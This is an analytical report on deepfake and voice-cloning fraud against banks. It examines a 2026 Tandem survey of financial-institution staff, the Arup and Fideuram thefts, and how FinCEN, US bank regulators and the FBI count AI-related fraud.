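# The September 2026 survey on deepfake incidents at US financial institutions

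## How deepfakes are used to deceive bank staff

In September the software company Tandem (2026) published a poll of 85 people who work at financial institutions. About a quarter said their organization had experienced a suspected or confirmed deepfake, voice-cloning or AI impersonation attempt, and roughly 8% were highly confident that their employees could detect one.

"Financial institution" here means a bank, credit union or similar firm that holds or moves customers' money. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to pass for a real person or event. Voice cloning is the audio version, in which software produces speech in a particular real person's voice. AI impersonation is a broader term for any use of AI to pose as someone else, including an email that a chatbot wrote in an executive's name.

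Definitions of "deepfake" vary. Tandem and the Citi Institute, a research unit of the bank Citi, count written content as a deepfake. FS-ISAC, a nonprofit through which financial firms share information about security threats, includes only video, audio and images in its guide *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024).

Social engineering and business email compromise are both much older than AI. Social engineering means deceiving a person into handing over money, access or information. In business email compromise, a fraudster tricks someone into making a payment by sending a message that seems to come from an executive, colleague or supplier.

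Suppose a payments clerk wires money because the chief financial officer appears to have asked for it. If a fraudster typed the request and sent it from a lookalike address, that is business email compromise with no AI involved. If a chatbot wrote the email, it is also AI impersonation, though not a deepfake in the narrower sense. A follow-up call in the officer's cloned voice would add a deepfake. All of these are social engineering because they deceive a person. Playing a cloned voice to a bank's voice-recognition system uses a deepfake but is not social engineering, because it deceives only software.

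### What a fake voice or face takes

To clone a voice, someone trains a model on recordings of a person speaking and then gives it text to speak, according to the Citi Institute. Many recordings of executives are public. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), an Italian news report on a bank fraud, mentions interviews, conferences and company videos. Junior staff have less of a public presence, and FS-ISAC notes that attackers usually capture their voices and faces from phone calls or online meetings. Rob Greig, chief information officer of the engineering firm Arup, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that copying a voice, an image or even a video takes "very little technical skill".

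Delays used to make it hard for fraudsters to hold a conversation in a fake voice. Speech tools once took four to seven seconds to turn an input into a voice, according to figures from the voice-security company Pindrop cited by the Citi Institute, and listeners could hear the pauses while the operator typed. That delay has nearly gone. A language model can now write the replies and send them directly to a speech engine, or the fraudster can talk while conversion software changes the pitch, timbre and accent.

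Live video is harder to fake than a phone call because the software has to reproduce facial movements and gestures along with the voice in real time. Makers of early video fakes avoided having to do this live by recording them beforehand, which works only as long as nobody on the other side expects an answer. The Citi Institute, writing in late 2025 or after, found blurring and unnatural pixelation in video fakes but described synthetic speech as seamless. A phone call also gives the listener nothing to look at. The Citi Institute adds that video is improving quickly, so the gap between video and voice is probably smaller by now.

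### The routes into an institution

FS-ISAC published its guide on October 24, 2024, and described the taxonomy in it as the first made for the financial sector. It has nine classes. Three of them concern technology for detecting or marking fakes: attacks on detection software, flaws in how firms build that software, and the removal of watermarks. The other six are threats to the institution itself:

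- customer fraud
- "person of interest" impersonation, meaning fakes of employees or public figures
- social engineering schemes
- insider threats
- information operations
- privacy threats

Information operations mostly affect a bank through the public and the markets. FS-ISAC's example is a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which sent the Dow Jones index down 85 points in four minutes in May 2023. Privacy threats include fakes of people who don't know the fakes exist. The remaining four classes cover the main ways someone can use a fake to get money or access from an institution.

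| Route | FS-ISAC class | Who or what the fake must fool |
|---|---|---|
| An "executive" asks for a payment | Social engineering; person-of-interest impersonation | An employee |
| A "customer" calls the contact center | Customer fraud | An employee, or voice-recognition software |
| An "employee" asks the help desk for a password reset | Person-of-interest impersonation; social engineering | An employee |
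| A fake candidate applies for a job | Insider threat | Recruiters and interviewers |
| A forged identity check opens an account | Customer fraud | Software, and an employee where one reviews the application |

FS-ISAC's classes overlap. It puts employee impersonation and voice phishing in different classes, but a call in a cloned executive's voice is both. The right-hand column is more useful than the middle one for an institution that wants to know how much depends on its staff.

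A caller posing as an executive usually asks someone in finance or wealth management for a transfer or confidential information. The request may come by phone or in a video meeting where some or all of the other participants are fake. The deception works largely because the employee's job is to carry out executives' instructions. The impersonated executive can also work for a client. In a 2020 case that FS-ISAC cites, a bank manager in Hong Kong transferred $35 million after receiving a call in the cloned voice of a company director and emails that supported the request.

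An attacker impersonating a customer clones the customer's voice from a sample and uses it with stolen personal details to request a transfer or a cash-out. Where a bank accepts the voice alone as proof of identity, software does the checking and no employee has a chance to notice the fake. In 2023, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter fooled her bank this way with a clone of her own voice. FS-ISAC puts fakes aimed at people in a separate category, "voice impersonation against human control", and gives the example of a client who has a dedicated contact or wealth manager. A clone probably matters most in that case, because the wealth manager knows the client's voice. An agent in a large contact center has usually never heard the caller before and has to rely on the personal details.

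An attacker who impersonates an employee and persuades the help desk to reset a password gains that employee's account, and with it whatever systems and data the employee can reach. The caller may pose as a junior employee. FS-ISAC observes that attackers who impersonate staff with little authority tend to create urgency so that a colleague will act. There is less published evidence on this route than on the others. Tandem lists "help desk exploitation" among the risks but gives no case, and FS-ISAC names help-desk staff as targets of fake executives but has no separate entry for password resets.

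Some impostors use deepfakes to pose as job candidates. Once hired, they may draw a salary for a sanctioned government, spy on the firm, steal data or install malicious software. FS-ISAC gives the example of a cybersecurity company that hired a North Korean IT worker with a deepfaked identity in 2024. The Citi Institute cites an estimate that such workers got into about 320 companies in one year, and it quotes an employer that examined 300 of the applications for a job and found more than a third to be outright fraudulent. These figures cover employers in general, many of them technology firms, and don't measure how often banks hire impostors. Interviewers can't compare the face on the screen with one they remember, because they have never met the real person and don't know whether there is one. It should help, though, that several people may assess a candidate over several weeks. FS-ISAC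 also warns that employing a sanctioned person may break the law even if the employer was deceived.

A fraudster can apply online for a new account using a forged document and a synthetic or swapped face. FS-ISAC cites an underground website that sold fake identification for $15, good enough to get past verification systems. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024, police broke up a gang that used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for loans from finance companies between September 2022 and July 2023. The sums involved came to HK$200,000 (about $26,000), and police arrested nine people. Where software alone compares the face with the document, staff alertness makes no difference, so Tandem's question about confidence in employees has little bearing on this kind of fraud or on cloned voices used on automated systems.

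### The Arup fraud of 2024

The best-known deepfake fraud against a company took about $25 million from Arup, an engineering firm. In 2026, Il Post mistakenly described the victim as an important financial institution. The case is still relevant to banks because the fraudsters targeted a finance department, which banks also have.

The scam began in January 2024, when an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, about a "confidential transaction". The Hong Kong government, which does not name the firm, describes the message as a phishing email. The employee had doubts at first, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*.

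The employee then received an invitation to a group video conference. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that four to six staff were in the meeting. They looked and sounded like colleagues the employee recognized, which settled the employee's doubts. HKFP (2024), a Hong Kong news site, reported that police later said everyone on the call except the victim was fake. According to The Standard, however, police said other employees had also been told to attend.

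The fraudsters had recorded the fakes in advance, using video and audio of the executives from YouTube, so the figures on the screen could not respond to anything. The "chief financial officer" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry. Tyler Chan Chi-wing, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, said this works because subordinates generally don't interrupt a supervisor, and a supervisor who claims to be very busy and leaves at once never has to clarify anything.

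After the meeting, the instructions continued by instant message. The Standard also mentions email and one-to-one video calls with staff in Hong Kong. Within a week, the employee had made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. The deception came to light when the employee raised the matter with headquarters, and police received a report on January 29.

Arup was not publicly known to be the victim until May, when it confirmed that "fake voices and images were used" and outlets such as Fortune (2024) reported the story. Arup said the attack had not compromised any of its internal systems. Greig calls the attack "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*.

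Most of the fraud was carried out through ordinary written messages, and without the video it would have been a standard business email compromise. The video convinced an employee who was already suspicious, and it only had to be believable for one scripted meeting. A single question to the "chief financial officer" might well have exposed the fake. Hong Kong police advise people to test callers by asking them questions or asking them to turn their head, but these tests will become less reliable as live video fakes improve.

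Other fraudsters soon tried the same thing. In May 2024, someone posing as a British finance chief contacted an employee of a multinational trading company on WhatsApp, used altered public footage to hold a video conference of nearly 30 minutes, and told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million.

### A bank as the target: Fideuram, 2026

In February 2026, fraudsters stole €95 million (about $108 million) from Fideuram, a private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* first reported the theft in September, and two unnamed sources confirmed the outline in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, so the details depend on those sources and the *Corriere*'s reconstruction.

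Fideuram's chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. The message hinted at technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly. The amount, close to €100 million, was normal for such a deal at a bank that manages €450 billion.

Molesini then received a call from someone who sounded like the managing partner of the Italian office of A&O Shearman, an international law firm, and who confirmed the instruction. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and recognized the voice, which the sources say was an AI clone. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) makes clear that the real lawyer was not involved. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and Molesini asked the finance director to start the transfers,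 which went mainly to China and Hong Kong.

In these accounts, the fraudsters cloned the lawyer's voice. The chief executive appears only in a text message, which a fraudster could have written without AI. As at Arup, the deepfake supported a request that the victim had already received in writing.

At Arup, the fraudsters deceived an employee taking orders from above, while at Fideuram they deceived the chairman, so the finance department received a real instruction from him. Training the finance staff to recognize a fake voice would not have helped, because there was none for them to detect. A rule that someone must independently confirm large transfers, whoever requests them, might have helped.

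Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Reports differ slightly on how much money was recovered. Reuters gives about €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves some €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Sky TG24 reports more than €40 million blocked in China and €13 million frozen in Portugal, which fits the Reuters figure. The €59 million given in il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) is the €95 million minus the missing €36 million. The missing money went through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrency. Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national, though Sky TG24 cautions that the name may belong to a false identity.

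The same prosecutors have two more voice-cloning cases at banks, according to il Giornale. In one, a manager authorized about €24 million of transactions in May after a similar deception. Investigators recovered part of the money in Barcelona after it had passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia. Prosecutors have so far found no link between the three cases.

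## What the survey asked and what it found

Tandem asked about any deepfake attempt, including those that failed immediately or that nobody could confirm. That covers a much wider range of events than thefts like those at Arup and Fideuram, which became public because they cost millions.

### The company and its webinar

Tandem sells governance, risk management and compliance software, which banks and credit unions use to keep the policies, risk assessments and audit records that their regulators expect. According to Tandem's *About Us*, it is a subsidiary of CoNetrix, a technology firm in Lubbock, Texas, that began providing IT support to community financial institutions in 1995. More than 1,700 institutions use Tandem's software, according to its *2025 Cybersecurity Report for the Financial Institution Industry* (2025).

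Tandem polled the 85 people during a webinar, "Deepfakes and The Future of Security Awareness". They had chosen to attend, so they may have had more reason than most to worry about deepfakes. Tandem doesn't give the webinar's date or the respondents' jobs. The jobs matter because a security officer is more likely than a branch manager to hear about a suspicious call elsewhere in the bank.

Tandem describes its annual cybersecurity survey much more fully than the deepfake poll. The 2025 edition had 310 respondents, who answered between June 2 and July 31. Of these, 72% worked for banks and 23% for credit unions, and 69% had cybersecurity among their duties. Tandem announced the 2026 edition on October 8 in its *News*, where the deepfake poll does not appear.

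### The incident question

"Has your organization experienced," Tandem asked, "a suspected or confirmed deepfake, voice cloning, or AI impersonation attempt?"

| Answer | Share | People, if all 85 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 21 |
| No | 52% | 44 |
| Don't know | 21% | 18 |
| Prefer not to say | 2% | 2 |

The head counts are calculated from the percentages. They add up to 85, so everyone in the poll probably answered this question. The one-in-four figure therefore represents about 21 people.

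Those 21 people may have meant very different incidents. One might have meant a call that the bank later proved had used a cloned voice, and another an email that a colleague thought a chatbot had written. Tandem did not separate suspected attempts from confirmed ones, or voice and video from text. It also set no time period, so a single suspicious phone call several years ago would justify a "yes". We can't tell from the answers whether any attempt succeeded or how much money anyone lost.

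Tandem reads the 21% who didn't know as a sign that some attempts "are likely going unrecognized". That is probably true, but these answers are weak evidence for it. A respondent may not know because another department handles such reports. An institution that missed every attempt against it could just as easily be among the 52% who said no. Without the people who didn't know or wouldn't say, the share answering "yes" rises to about 32%, or 21 of 65.

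Tandem also writes that its result "aligns with the assumption" that roughly one in four organizations reported an incident. It cites no outside source for this assumption, which appears to restate the poll's own result.

### Worries, training and confidence

When asked which deepfake scenario concerned them most, 38% of respondents chose social engineering and 36% chose voice cloning. If all 85 answered, that is 32 people and 31 people, so the order means very little. The two options also overlap, so their combined share, about three-quarters of respondents, is more informative. Both ranked ahead of what Tandem calls high-profile scenarios, such as fake videos or vendor impersonation. Tandem concludes that institutions worry more about fraud than about damage to their reputation.

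Tandem presents the results on training, verification and exercises as charts and gives no percentages in the text. On training, the text mentions only "strong training adoption". In the 2025 survey, 96% of institutions used phishing tests, in which staff receive simulated scam emails, and 95% used video or online courses. Those figures cover ordinary security training and don't show how many institutions taught their staff about deepfakes.

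Tandem's text gives advice on verification but reports no results on it. It recommends callbacks, with no exceptions for executives or important vendors. In a callback, an employee confirms a request by calling the supposed requester on a number already on file.

Tandem says that most organizations have not tested their response in realistic scenarios. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026), an article in the trade publication Canadian HR Reporter, says more specifically that most had not run a tabletop exercise on deepfakes, in which staff talk through how they would respond to an imagined attack.

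Roughly 8% of respondents, or about seven people, had high confidence in their employees' ability to detect "AI-driven threats". Most of the others had "only moderate or low confidence", and Tandem's text does not give separate figures for moderate and low. Tandem suggests that the lack of testing may help explain the lack of confidence, but it does not test this by comparing respondents whose institutions had run exercises with those whose institutions had not.

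In the 2025 survey, 61% of respondents were very or extremely confident that their institution could detect an incident as it was happening. That question covered every kind of cybersecurity incident and all the ways an institution might detect one, including monitoring software. The much lower figure from the webinar, 8%, came from a narrower question about employees. A bank could reasonably trust its software to detect an intruder on the network and still doubt that a clerk would recognize a cloned voice.

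### What the webinar taught

Two Tandem employees, Weathers and Richardson (2026), gave a talk called *Deepfakes and the Future of Security Awareness*, the same title as the webinar. Their slides are dated April 3, 2026, and probably come from an in-person session, because they end with a link to the page for KEYS, Tandem's annual conference, and the offer of a sticker for filling out a survey. The webinar may have differed in places.

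Weathers and Richardson's definition of a deepfake covers only audio, video and images, but their list of types includes "chat generated impersonation" alongside voice cloning, video manipulation and synthetic identities. Anyone who heard that list before answering the poll had a reason to count written messages. Tandem does not say whether it asked the poll questions before or after the teaching. The order could also have affected answers to the confidence question, because people who have just heard how convincing fakes are may trust their colleagues less.

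Weathers and Richardson then give four reasons why people believe a fake: it feels real, familiar, urgent and overwhelming. They link each reason to a part of the brain, such as the amygdala for urgency. Tandem's report gives the same four reasons just after the figure for respondents who didn't know whether anyone had targeted their organization. The explanation comes from the talk, and the poll didn't test it.

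For spotting a fake, the slides offer memory aids:

- **Visual cues, the "5 B's":** blurry, blinking, blocking, bumpy, balanced
- **Audio cues, the "5 S's":** sync, stop, sound, static, strange
- **Behavioral cues, the "4 U's":** urgent, unusual, unfamiliar, underhanded

Tandem's *Can You Spot a Deepfake?*, an article for employees, explains many of the signs on lists like these. Signs in video include robotic blinking, a face lit differently from the room, skin without pores, and warping when the head moves. Those in audio include lips out of step with the words, odd phrasing, and a flat voice with no natural breathing. Tandem writes that cloned voices can't fully reproduce natural speech, but the Citi Institute describes synthetic speech as seamless, which suggests that this advice is going out of date.

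Behavioral cues depend less on the quality of the fake. Weathers and Richardson divide urgency into eight tactics, several of which closely fit the frauds at Arup and Fideuram. "Secrecy" matches the "confidential transaction" at Arup, and "limited interaction window" matches the fake finance chief's hurried exit from the meeting. The Fideuram message hinting at technical problems is an example of "fake technical constraints".

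The slides also contrast passive and active liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera. An active check requires the person to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only analyzes the picture.

Weathers and Richardson then tell their audience not to ask "Is this a deepfake?" and to ask "What risk does this create?" instead. They suggest five questions for an employee who receives a request:

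1. What story is this telling?
2. What action does the person want?
3. Is urgency overriding the normal process?
4. Who benefits if I comply?
5. Have I verified the request through a trusted channel?

An employee can answer all five questions without deciding whether a voice is real, so the 8% figure is less alarming than it first appears. Tandem asked how well employees could detect AI-driven threats, but an employee who follows the talk's advice would stop a fraudulent payment without detecting the threat. The share of institutions that always verify large payments would better measure how well protected they are.

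The talk ends by advising employees to pause, verify through a trusted channel, call back and allow no exceptions. Employees who suspect a fake should alert the responsible team and hand over the evidence, without forwarding the suspicious material to others.

### From the poll to the headline

The wording of the finding changed in several steps, and most of the changes are in Tandem's own report.

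| Where | Who | What | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll question | "your organization" | "attempt" | "suspected or confirmed" |
| Tandem, summary | "roughly 1 in 4" institutions | "incidents" | "suspected or confirmed" |
| Tandem, commentary | "Nearly 25% of respondents" | "incident" | "known" |
| Wilson, headline | "1 in 4 financial institutions" | "deepfake incidents" | Not stated |

Replacing "attempt" with "incident" makes the result sound more serious. Many readers will take an incident to mean that something went wrong, while an attempt may be a phone call that an employee ended after ten seconds. "Known" is wrong because the question explicitly included suspected attempts. The headline is also narrower than the question, which covered AI impersonation in general.

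Wilson's opening sentence restores "suspected or confirmed", and the article gives the number of respondents and the 21% who were unsure. But like Tandem's summary, it treats a count of 85 people as a count of institutions. Two colleagues from one bank could both have attended the webinar and reported the same phone call. When the article first appeared on September 16, its headline ended with ": report", which at least showed that the claim came from someone else, but that ending was gone by the next day.

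The description of the confidence result changed in a similar way. Below the headline, the article refers to "low confidence in employees' ability to identify AI-generated scams". Tandem's summary also uses "low confidence", but the detailed text uses "moderate or low". It would be accurate to write that few respondents were highly confident, but "low confidence" would misdescribe the typical answer if most of the others chose "moderate".

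Wilson also cites the survey for the claim that attempts "increasingly surface" in everyday HR and administrative work, such as payment requests and help desk communications. Tandem's report lists similar activities, but as places where institutions should strengthen their controls. It has no data on where attempts arrive and no earlier poll that could show an increase.

To make the story relevant to Canadian readers, Wilson adds two other figures. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said in April 2025 that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years, and Canadians lost more than $49 million to job and employment scams in 2024. Wilson concludes that AI impersonation is "no longer a hypothetical risk" for Canadian financial institutions, but acknowledges that Canadian data are limited. Neither figure measures attacks on those institutions, though the conclusion may well be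 right.

### The products in the report

Tandem ends its report by recommending four of its own products. Incident Management provides ready-made procedures for responding to an attack, and Phishing and Training teaches employees to recognize one. Risk Assessment records who is responsible for which risks and whether the controls work. Audit Management collects the evidence an institution shows its examiners.

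Exercises are where the problems Tandem reports most closely match the products it sells. The company reports that most organizations haven't tested their response, and it sells deepfake scenarios for tabletop exercises as well as a deepfake awareness course. The webinar also had a sales purpose. *Deepfakes and the Future of Security Awareness*, Tandem's notice for the session, calls awareness training "your best defense" and invites viewers to see how Tandem can help. Weathers and Richardson's slides show Tandem's incident management and phishing products shortly before the recap.

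This commercial interest gives Tandem a motive to choose the more alarming wording where the data allow a milder one, as with "known" incidents and "low" confidence, but it is no reason to think that the company misreported the answers. Some of its advice has little to do with sales, such as calling back a supposed executive, which requires only a phone and a number already on file.

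## What counts as a deepfake incident, in the survey and in official records

The word "incident" doesn't specify how sure an institution is, how far the fraud got, or whether it involved a deepfake or some other use of AI. Official records use different criteria for these distinctions, so they are hard to compare with Tandem's poll.

### Three distinctions

**Suspected or confirmed.** A suspicion may rest only on an employee's impression that a voice sounded wrong. Confirmation takes evidence, and evidence of impersonation may not be enough. If the real chief financial officer says she never called, the bank knows that someone impersonated her but not whether the impostor used AI, because a good mimic on a bad line might also have fooled the employee. Tandem's question counts suspicions and doesn't specify whether a confirmed incident requires proof of AI use or only of impersonation. *Deepfakes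 Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey of cybersecurity leaders that also asks about "suspected" incidents.

**Attempt, success or loss.** An attempt is a try at deceiving someone. It succeeds when that person acts on it, and it causes a loss when money or data is gone as a result. A success doesn't always lead to a loss. For example, a help-desk employee may reset a password for an impostor, but the security team may lock the account before the impostor uses it. The loss can also be smaller than the amount first taken, as at Fideuram, which recovered more than half of the money.

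Tandem's question covers both deepfakes and other AI impersonation, but cloned voices and chatbot-written emails call for different defenses. A bank can filter email before an employee reads it, while a phone call usually reaches the employee directly. Cloning a voice also requires a recording of the person being imitated, which a written message does not.

### Four hard cases

The question's wording covers an email that a chatbot wrote in a supplier's name, asking an employee to send payment to a new account. Tandem's FAQ lists AI-generated phishing emails among the most common deepfake attacks on financial institutions. But the respondents answered before Tandem published that FAQ, and they probably had something narrower in mind. Chatbots are so widely used that most institutions have surely received a phishing email written with one. If every respondent had counted such emails, far more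 than 25% should have answered "yes".

The second case is a strange call that nobody recorded. The caller claimed to be a customer, paused in odd places and hung up when the employee asked a security question. The call counts as a suspected attempt, though the caller may have been a real customer with a poor connection who lost patience. The survey question cannot exclude such false alarms. An institution that encourages its staff to report anything odd will collect more of them, and could look more heavily attacked than one where nobody reports anything.

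In the third case, an employee receives a call in the chief executive's voice and follows the rules by calling back on the number on file. The real chief executive knows nothing about the request, so the attempt fails. The case still counts as a "yes", though many people would call it a success for the bank's controls.

The fourth case is the hardest. A fraudster clones a grandson's voice and persuades a customer to send bail money, and the customer goes to the bank and makes the transfer. The bank has carried out its customer's genuine instruction, so it is unclear whether "your organization" has experienced an AI impersonation attempt. Tandem's FAQ describes attackers who pose as executives, employees or customers. It doesn't mention customers' relatives, but the survey question doesn't rule them out. The case is harder still if the caller pretends to be the bank's fraud department, because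 the fraudster is then impersonating the organization but deceiving the customer. A respondent who works in customer protection might answer "yes" to both versions, while one who looks after the bank's own network might answer "no".

FS-ISAC lists the victims and the recipients of deepfakes separately, and a survey could do the same. The recipient sees or hears the fake, but someone else may bear the loss. At Fideuram, the chairman took the call and the bank lost the money. In the bail case, the bank is neither recipient nor victim, because the customer both receives the fake and bears the loss.

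### Why a cloned voice is hard to prove

A forged identity document stays on file, so a bank can examine it again months later. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) says banks often discover AI-made documents by rechecking the papers from an account opening. They can search the web for the photograph, which may appear in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. They can also inspect the file's metadata or run detection software on it. FinCEN treats most of the warning signs as reasons to look more closely, not as proof.

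A phone call may leave no recording to examine. Many contact centers record calls, but someone impersonating an executive is more likely to call an employee's direct line or mobile phone, or to use WhatsApp. The bank may then have only the time and duration of the call, a number the caller may have faked, and the employee's memory of the voice. That memory is poor evidence because it changes with what the employee learns later. An employee who believed the voice during the call may well remember it as slightly mechanical after learning of the fraud.

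A recording helps, but it may not show whether the voice was synthetic. Phone lines carry only part of the range of a human voice, so they lose detail that software could use to tell synthetic speech from natural speech. The software gives a probability, and the bank usually has no second recording of the fraudster to check it against. The strongest evidence would be the fraudster's computer or confession, which investigators seldom get when the money has gone abroad.

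The bank also has little reason to find out whether the voice was cloned or mimicked by a person. A failed attempt leaves no loss to investigate, and after a successful one the urgent task is to trace and freeze the money, which knowing how the voice was produced doesn't help with. Even in the Fideuram case, which prosecutors are investigating, the only public evidence that the lawyer's voice was cloned is what unnamed sources told reporters.

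Confirmed deepfake voice calls are therefore probably rare, and a survey that counted only those would miss most deepfake calls. Tandem had good reason to include suspected attempts, but it would have been more useful to ask about them separately.

### FinCEN's alert and the missing count

When a US financial institution suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. These reports are the closest thing to an official record of deepfake fraud at banks. In an alert published on November 13, 2024, FinCEN said that since 2023 institutions had filed more reports describing the "suspected use" of deepfakes, but it did not say how many.

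FinCEN defines deepfakes broadly, as realistic but inauthentic video, pictures, audio and text, which is closer to Tandem's usage than to FS-ISAC's. Its definition covers schemes against both customers and institutions. A bank could therefore report a case as deepfake fraud if a customer paid bail money to a scammer using a deepfake of their grandson, even though nobody had deceived the bank.

Most of the alert concerns identity documents. FinCEN's analysis of the reports indicated that criminals had used AI to alter or generate images for driver's licenses and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen personal details. They had opened accounts this way and used them to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, such as check fraud and loan fraud. The alert contains less evidence about the impersonation of executives. FinCEN writes that criminals have "reportedly" done this,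 and it refers to other government agencies and to news coverage, including CNN's story about the Arup fraud.

The nine warning signs follow the same pattern:

- **Photos and documents:** the customer's photo looks altered or doesn't fit the stated age; several documents contradict one another; the photo matches one in a gallery of AI-generated faces; detection software flags a photo or video.
- **Behavior during identity checks:** the customer uses a webcam plugin, which can play a prepared video in place of a live one, or blames technical glitches and asks to switch to another channel; the customer refuses multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.
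- **Text:** software flags the customer's profile or answers as possibly AI-generated.
- **Location and device:** these don't fit the customer's documents.
- **Account activity:** a new or little-used account shows rapid transactions, large payments to risky recipients such as gambling sites, or many rejected payments.

All nine items on the list describe a customer or an account, so they would not help a payments clerk recognize a call that imitates the chief financial officer's voice. An institution that relied only on this list would find, and report to FinCEN, more forged documents than cloned voices.

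To make the reports easier to find, FinCEN asked institutions to write the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in a particular field of the SAR and again in the narrative. FinCEN could then count the reports that contain the term. But its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, which covers the year the alert came out, lists the alert and its date without a count. In the previous edition, FinCEN (2025) included a column of SAR counts, with 320 for an alert on the financing of Hamas and 1,250 for one on fraud with a pandemic tax credit. FinCEN dropped the column the following year, and there appears to be no published count of deepfake SARs elsewhere.

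A count of SARs containing the key term would be useful, but it would need careful interpretation. Institutions filed about 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, and the term appears in one only if a bank employee remembers to include it. A bank may also omit the term because it is certain of the crime but never suspects AI. Several banks may report the same scheme if the money passed through all of them. The count would show how often institutions suspected a deepfake and said so, which is less than the number of deepfakes and might be more than the number of separate frauds.

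### What the 36-hour rule covers

US banks must tell their main federal regulator about serious computer incidents within 36 hours, but most large deepfake frauds probably don't fall under this rule.

The rule comes from three agencies that supervise banks, and its definitions are in the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). Banks have had to comply since May 2022. An event must pass two tests before a bank has to report it:

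1. It must be a "computer-security incident", meaning that it actually harmed an information system or the information in it. Harm includes exposing information, corrupting it or making it unavailable.
2. It must also be a "notification incident", meaning that it has materially disrupted the bank's operations or is reasonably likely to. A bank meets this test if, for example, it can't serve a material portion of its customers, if it could lose a business line that matters to its revenue, or if the disruption threatens the country's financial stability.

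The 36 hours start when the bank determines that both are true. The agencies' examples are an attack that floods a bank's website with traffic and keeps customers out of their accounts for an extended period, and a hack that disables banking operations. They also mention ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

If a cloned voice persuades a clerk to wire $25 million, the payment system has worked as designed, its data is accurate, and customers can still use their accounts. Because the fraud didn't affect the computers, it probably fails the first test and almost certainly fails the second, however large the sum. If a cloned voice instead persuaded the help desk to reset a password, and the intruder then read customer files, that would be a computer-security incident because it exposed information. The bank would have to notify its regulator only if the incident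 had caused, or was likely to cause, a material disruption.

The agencies originally proposed a broader definition that included potential harm and breaches of a bank's own security policies. Most of those who commented on the definition thought it went too far. The final rule dropped both criteria, according to *Federal Banking Regulators Mandate Cybersecurity Incident Notification*, a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. An employee skipping a mandatory callback might have raised the question of whether an incident had occurred under the proposal, but a failed deepfake attempt plainly doesn't count as one under the final rule.

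The rule does not cover credit unions, because the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC do not supervise them. Banks can still report frauds in other ways. The three agencies note that they already learn of some incidents through SARs, and they expect banks to contact law enforcement about possible crimes. A low number of 36-hour notifications is therefore not evidence that deepfake fraud is rare.

### How the FBI counts AI

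The most widely quoted official figures on AI and fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from the public and from businesses. Its latest annual report, the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), records 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. The report is the first in the series to have a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

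| 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, all crimes | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses, all crimes | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Complaints, business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Losses, business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

Most of the $893 million has little to do with deceiving bank staff. Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, and people aged 60 or over reported $352 million of the total. Business email compromise is the category closest to the frauds at Arup and Fideuram, but AI appears in only about one in 180 of those complaints. The shares are calculated from the FBI's figures.

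The FBI counts a complaint as "AI-related" if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review complaints "as appropriate". They give each complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud, and can then add descriptors such as "AI Related". The label doesn't require anyone to have examined a recording or an email, and it depends heavily on whether the complainant thought to mention AI.

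This can inflate the figure. If someone reports losing money on a fake trading platform that promised "AI-powered" returns, the complaint mentions AI, so the definition would let an analyst label it AI-related even if the criminals used none. The FBI doesn't say how often this happens, but the risk seems greatest for investment scams, which account for most of the money.

The definition also leaves out every victim who didn't notice the use of AI. A company that paid a false invoice has no reason to mention AI if the email looked normal. For business email compromise, this second error is surely the larger one. Fraudsters have had good chatbots for years, and it is hard to believe they used AI in only 135 of nearly 25,000 cases. The $30 million is better read as the losses in cases where someone recognized or suspected AI.

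The FBI makes a similar point about investment scams, but its argument is weak. It compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment losses and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. Victims probably do miss a great deal of AI, but we would see the same gap if most of these scams had used no AI.

Like the banks, the FBI often can't tell whether AI was used, so its wording is cautious in places. It describes losses from romance scams with a "likely" AI connection, and says impostors in online job interviews use "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes". Its account of business email compromise includes both emails written by chatbots and cloned voices. The FBI doesn't divide the 135 complaints between the two, so we can't work out how many involved a deepfake in the narrower sense.

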